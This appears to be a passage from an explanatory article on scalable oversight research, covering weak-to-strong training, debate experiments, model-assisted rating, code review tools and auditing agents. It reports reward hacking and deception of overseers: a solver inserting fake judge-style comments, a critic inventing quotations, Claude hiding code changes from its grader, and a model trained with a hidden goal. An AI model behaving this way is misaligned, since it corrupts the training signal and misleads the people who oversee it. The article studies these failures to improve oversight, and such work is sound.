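3. They test whether the strong model has learned the task or just copied the supervisor's mistakes.

This is called weak-to-strong training. It can work if the strong model already has most of the necessary ability, so that the labels mainly show it what people want. The small model's mistakes also have to be irregular. If it always accepted programs that ignored part-years, the strong model would probably learn to accept them too.

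Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 70% with weak labels and 80% with correct ones, the PGR is 0.5.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could improve such methods. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic.

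The agents' best method also worked on maths and code, but another of their methods failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could be chance. The agents also found ways to score well without using the weak labels, so a high PGR doesn't prove that weak supervision worked. On the maths test, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right.

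### Testing with known answers

Researchers can't tell whether a method led people to the right answer unless they know that answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this makes scalable oversight hard to verify, because people struggle to evaluate the tasks that need it.

One solution is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result at the end. Researchers hope that methods that succeed here will also succeed where no experts exist (*What Is AI Safety?*, 2025), but the experiment can't confirm this.

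Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. The participants answered multiple-choice questions, first with help from a chatbot and then, on different questions, without it. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, so they couldn't read the whole story. Each participant answered 100 questions under each condition:

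| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. Individual participants closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. But no experts took part. The expert score for MMLU is an estimate of what a committee of experts would get, and the one for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit.

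The participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. They asked about each answer separately, restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and requested quotations they could look up in the story. They still accepted some false claims that sounded plausible. Even when the group's combined confidence was at its 99% maximum, its answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

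The experiment was also easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Each group had only five people, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did better alone than the model. The exclusions kept the model "sandwiched" between the participants and the experts, but made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless.

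### Debate experiments before 2025

Many early debate experiments created a knowledge gap by hiding information from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the researcher Julian Michael, describes a typical design. Two debaters have read a story and can quote from it, while the judge sees only their arguments and the quotations. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

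*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on debate, which had mixed results. Short debates didn't help people in 2022, but in 2023 and 2024 debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy when the story was hidden from judges. A 2024 study found that when judges could see all the information, debate wasn't consistently better than letting them answer directly. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge getting better at checking answers.

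The comparison with consultancy also favours debate, because someone in a debate always argues for the right answer, while the adviser in a consultancy does so only half the time. Elasky and colleagues prefer to let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Otherwise, consultancy may look weak only because the researchers made the adviser defend answers it would have rejected.

### The agent score difference

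In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure of oversight. If a model happens to be honest 90% of the time, a judge that believes whatever the model says will be right 90% of the time without providing any oversight. If the model started lying more, the judge would believe it just as often.

Their measure, the agent score difference (ASD), shows how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth. The researchers have a model argue for the correct answer in one run and for a wrong answer in another. Each time, they record how probable the judge considers the answer that the model defended:

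ASD = log(probability given to the true answer) − log(probability given to the false answer)

If a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in the first run and the false answer 0.6 in the second, the ASD is about 0.29. For the judge that believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero.

The researchers' experiment used 100 school maths problems. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the agents were stronger models, some with a calculator. To avoid infinite values, they replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors. The ASD then simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it can't exceed 2:

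| Method | ASD | Average difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument from one model | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate worked best, but only slightly better than leaving the judge to work alone. It raised the average probability the judge gave to the correct answer from about 81% to 85%. Consultancy was much worse than no help. The judge could question the consultant, but this seems to have made the judge easier to mislead.

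Consultancy resembles normal chatbot use, in which a person asks one model a question, reads its answer, perhaps asks a follow-up and decides whether to believe it. A real chatbot doesn't defend a wrong answer half the time, but the low ASD suggests that a user would have trouble noticing if it did.

The benchmark relies on models that lie when researchers tell them to, and a model with its own reasons for deceiving people might lie differently. The ASD is also an average, so a method could score well and still miss a rare, disastrous lie. The researchers suggest measuring the worst cases too.

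### More recent debate experiments

#### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming and logic problems in May 2026. One model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. The researchers measured macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions, and compared debate with a version of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own answer:

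| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking when given a critique. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points.

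Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. A single critique may therefore be enough for this kind of checking, and would cost less. The researchers suggest testing in advance whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and testing whether the critic beats the judge again requires problems with known answers.

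#### People and models as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment with 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological topics. They chose participants so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

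Debate clearly moved people toward the correct answer, but their accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. This part of the experiment had only about 90 people, so the margin of error is around ±10 points. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve the results.

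Model judges that had no mistaken belief planted in their instructions gave mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The stronger models started with high scores and had little room to improve, so their results aren't directly comparable with people's. But the drop in Gemma's score shows that a debate can confuse a weak judge so badly that it does no better than chance.

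When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 served as a panel of judges, a judge that was alone in having the right answer abandoned it during discussion 26% of the time, while a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer switched to the right one only 18% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%.

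#### Training with debate

Debate was originally a way to train models, and a model in training has many chances to discover what fools its judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026 on hard maths problems. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as both solver and critic, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

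Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments written to look like the judge's. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

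The stability matters more than the extra two points because, when nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't see accuracy falling and so don't know when to stop training. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions didn't solve this problem, because the solver learned to exploit that judge even faster.

The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early tests without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing very long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply partly compensated for the weaker judge, so extra rounds may be useful in training even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

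In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. A critic trained directly on the correct answers could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but one that had to convince the judge improved only slowly. A strong model may therefore be able to identify the correct answer and still have trouble convincing a weak supervisor of it. Kenton and colleagues expect convincing the judge to be even harder on questions without a definite answer, where the judge may have much more trouble telling a sound argument from a persuasive one.

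## How is scalable oversight used in practice?

Companies mostly use simpler methods than debate. They have models grade training data against written principles, gather evidence for human raters, comment on code, or search for failures in other models. People still set the standards and make some of the decisions.

### Training against written principles

Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare two replies, then making the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. Anthropic's original Constitutional AI method used a model for some of these comparisons. In the first phase, the model criticised and rewrote its own replies using a list of principles. In the second, a model used the principles to choose the more harmless of two replies, and these choices replaced all human labels on harmlessness. In Anthropic's own tests, the resulting model was more helpful and more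 harmless than one trained on human feedback.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a much more detailed set of principles, which it calls Claude's constitution (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, writes replies that follow it, and ranks possible replies, all of which Anthropic can use to train later models.

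People write the constitution and still do some of the grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says paid workers choose between replies, evaluate safety and try to make models misbehave. Neither document says how much of the training feedback comes from people, so outsiders can't tell how much human labelling the method replaces.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose changes and that staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI trains models towards the spec and tests them against it, but leaves the details of training out of it. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

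Models also help measure the results. In one test, Anthropic (2026) gives Claude 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. Another Claude model checks whether the two answers in each pair are similar in depth and quality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% when developers accessed it directly. However, the grader could miss a political slant it shares with the model it grades.

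Models can also fool automated graders during training. Anthropic saw Claude hide changes to code from the system that graded its work, so that the code would pass. Anthropic later gave models records of these sessions and asked them to summarise the work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often the trick worked during training.

This kind of model feedback mainly saves money and time, since a person can usually tell which of two replies is more harmful but can't compare millions of pairs.

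### Helping human raters

Google DeepMind calls its scalable oversight research "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also mean grading very large numbers of outputs. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers says her team wants people and models working together to rate answers more accurately than either could alone. The team started with fact-checking, which is hard for people but has more objective answers than questions of quality or taste.

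In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. A fact-checking model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and decided whether the sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence. Workers recruited online also rated the sentences, and high-quality raters supplied the reference labels.

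The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the workers' majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts on those 280 sentences and the model's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

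The researchers then tried nine ways of helping workers with the uncertain sentences. These are three of them:

| What workers saw | Effect when the model was right | Effect when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No significant change |
| The same, plus the model's reasoning and verdicts | Accuracy rose to 86% | Accuracy fell significantly |
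| Two opposing arguments, as in a debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the first improved accuracy overall. Workers who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much, even when the model was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that raters might always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them a persuasive explanation. The debate version had twice as much text as the next longest, so workers may have ignored it.

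When several workers judged each sentence with search results and quotations, their combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because workers from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual workers averaged 82.7% without help, up from 75.1% at the start. Quotations no longer helped them, and seeing everything, including the model's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A company that gives its raters an assistant therefore needs to keep checking that the assistant helps.

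The study measured the accuracy of the labels, but not whether a model trained on them would make fewer factual errors.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Sending uncertain cases to people can't correct the mistakes a model makes confidently. In the Google DeepMind study, about 125 of the model's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences that would not have gone to a person.

Suppose a platform uses a judge to grade 10,000 outputs. The judge is uncertain about 1,500 of them, which go to people, and confident about the other 8,500. The platform doesn't know whether its judge is more like A or B:

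| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among 1,500 uncertain verdicts | 600 | 600 |
| Mistakes among 8,500 confident verdicts | 85 | 680 |
| Expected mistakes in a random sample of 500 confident verdicts | 5 | 40 |

Judge B makes more than half of its mistakes in confident verdicts, so people who check only the uncertain cases will miss them. They will find 600 mistakes with either judge, and could easily conclude that the judge is uncertain about most of the cases it gets wrong. Checking a random sample of the confident verdicts shows the difference between the two judges.

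If the sample contains 40 mistakes, the platform can estimate that 8% of the confident verdicts are wrong, give or take about 2.4 percentage points, or between about 480 and 880 of the 8,500. People have checked 2,000 outputs instead of 10,000. They have corrected only 40 of the confident mistakes, but the platform can use the estimate to adjust the overall score, or it can send more cases to people.

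The sample has to be random. Suppose judge B wrongly passes 200 answers that contain an invented fee, all with complete confidence, because it wasn't given the contract. A random sample of 500 verdicts would include about 12 of them, enough for someone to notice the pattern. If people instead checked the 500 verdicts with the next lowest confidence, they might find more mistakes but none of these.

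The people checking the sample also have to be accurate. If they get 20% of pass-or-fail grades wrong, independently of the judge's errors, they will disagree with judge B on about 124 of the 500 outputs, but the judge will be right in about 92 of those cases. A platform could use experts or several raters per output for the random sample, and ordinary raters for the uncertain cases.

### Code review

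#### CriticGPT

In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, recorded what they had changed, and then rated critiques of the code. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings. Because the contractors knew about at least one bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

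CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing code alone, but it also invented more problems. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques found more real problems than contractors working alone and reported fewer false ones than CriticGPT alone.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they lowered the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% seems to cover only answers in which the critic had reported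 a problem.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better training data and therefore better models. They didn't test this because it would have been too expensive. The code samples were also short, and the critic couldn't look through a whole project.

#### The deployed reviewer

OpenAI's later code reviewer can read a project's whole codebase and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that by October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. It also reviews every change proposed inside the company. The developer reads its comments and decides what to do about them.

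The reviewer deliberately misses some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The researchers want each comment to have the highest possible value under this formula:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer needs 15 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm costs another 30 minutes in lost concentration and trust:

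| Possible bug | Time saved if the comment is right | Chance that it is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 30 minutes | 50% | −15 minutes |
| Minor | 30 minutes | 90% | +9 minutes |
| Serious | 10 hours | 10% | +18 minutes |

The reviewer should therefore mention a minor bug only when it is fairly sure, but a serious one may be worth mentioning even if it is probably wrong. Whether a comment is worth making depends heavily on how long it takes to check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) describes several comments that seemed wrong and turned out to be right only after an hour's work. If checking takes an hour, the third comment has an expected value of −27 minutes.

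The automated checks OpenAI uses to train models that write code are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. False alarms matter less here than in the deployed reviewer because no developer has to deal with them. The training checks can also use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended.

OpenAI mainly measures how developers respond to the reviewer's comments. Developers changed their code after 53% of its comments on code written by people and 46% of its comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. These figures suggest the comments are useful, but a developer can accept a wrong comment or ignore a correct one. Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

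The number of bugs the reviewer misses is harder to measure. OpenAI tested the reviewer on a set of known bugs, but these were only bugs that people had already confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes now need later fixes, but they give no figures.

The same model writes code and reviews it, so it could fail to notice its own kinds of mistakes or learn to write code that passes its own review. The researchers watch for this by comparing the reviewer's results on human-written and AI-written code, and they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. They say they have no clean way to measure the problem directly. Developers may also treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz says people at OpenAI have already started to rely on the reviewer in this way.

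### Looking for failures from outside

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, builds tools for studying how AI systems behave. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) argues that oversight should cover more than training a model to match human judgments. Even a well-trained model becomes part of a larger system of users, tools and other software, any of which can change. The people responsible therefore need to keep measuring how close the system is to failing and which changes bring it closer.

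By this definition, much of what third-party platforms do, including testing live applications, could count as oversight. The definition is broader than the one most researchers use, because it covers routine monitoring as well as oversight of work that people can't judge unaided.

#### From a vague description to a rubric

An evaluator first has to define the behaviour to look for. People can often recognise cheating or flattery but struggle to describe them precisely, and model judges may take a loosely written rubric too literally. A single agent's transcript can also be hundreds of thousands of tokens long (Transluce).

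Transluce's tool Docent can help to write the rubric. Transluce describes these steps:

1. The user describes a behaviour, such as "cases where the agent repeatedly calls a missing utility".
2. A model reads a sample of transcripts and proposes a rubric with a decision procedure.
3. The model points out unclear cases and asks questions. One might be whether two failed calls count as "repeatedly".
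4. The user answers, and the model revises the rubric until the user is satisfied.
5. A model judge applies the rubric to all the transcripts.

The user can also label some transcripts by hand and ask the model to revise the rubric where the judge disagrees with those labels. The user defines the behaviour, and the judge reads most of the transcripts. Even a clear rubric can leave out something important, and the judge can misapply it.

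Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent. In June 2026, it released a more flexible method, described in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026). A coding agent writes a program that selects transcripts, has a model read them and combines the results. Transluce says users can inspect the program and approve each step in which a model reads transcripts, or turn on automatic approval. They can also add human labels to measure how well the judge performs.

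Transluce also warns users not to ask a model to confirm a theory. A model asked how two transcripts differ is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a real one. It is safer to have the model measure each transcript separately and let a person compare the results.

#### Investigator agents

Some behaviours are too rare to show up in a collection of ordinary transcripts. To find them, Transluce trains investigator agents, models that write prompts to trigger a particular behaviour. In one of Schwettmann's examples, an investigator wrote as an anxious, depressed user, and a Qwen model responded by encouraging self-harm.

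An investigator learns from rewards, but when a behaviour is very rare, almost none of its prompts earn one. Transluce therefore uses a second model that produces the behaviour more often, and calculates how likely the tested model is to write the same responses. Suppose the second model shows the behaviour in half of its responses, and the tested model is one ten-thousandth as likely to write each of those. The tested model must then show the behaviour at least once in 20,000 responses on average. The investigator can learn to raise this minimum even without an example of the tested model showing the behaviour.

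Transluce calls its version of this calculation the propensity bound. It has used the method on open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen (3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*).

The bound applies to the prompts the investigator writes, so it doesn't show how often real users would see the behaviour. Schwettmann says evaluators also need to know how common such situations are, which they could learn from real conversations or estimate with simulated users.

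A model may be unsafe even if an investigator agent finds no problems. Anthropic tested a different kind of investigator agent on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal only 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often because it fixated on an early theory. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

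### Deployed tools and the research ambition

The deployed tools mostly help people with work they could check themselves if they had time. OpenAI's reviewer comes closest to the harder problem of supervising a system with more expertise than its supervisor. It sometimes finds bugs that an experienced developer struggles to understand, though the developer can still run the code and investigate.

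The more ambitious methods have had less success outside the laboratory tests described earlier. Debate didn't help the workers in Google DeepMind's study, though the researchers hadn't trained their model to argue both sides. McAleese and colleagues described critiques as the first step of recursive reward modelling and didn't know whether the next steps would work. Trębacz says that developers' reactions to the deployed reviewer could be used to train it.

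Testing these methods may also become harder. Jain and colleagues expect reference labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and think there may already be no good way to collect them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.
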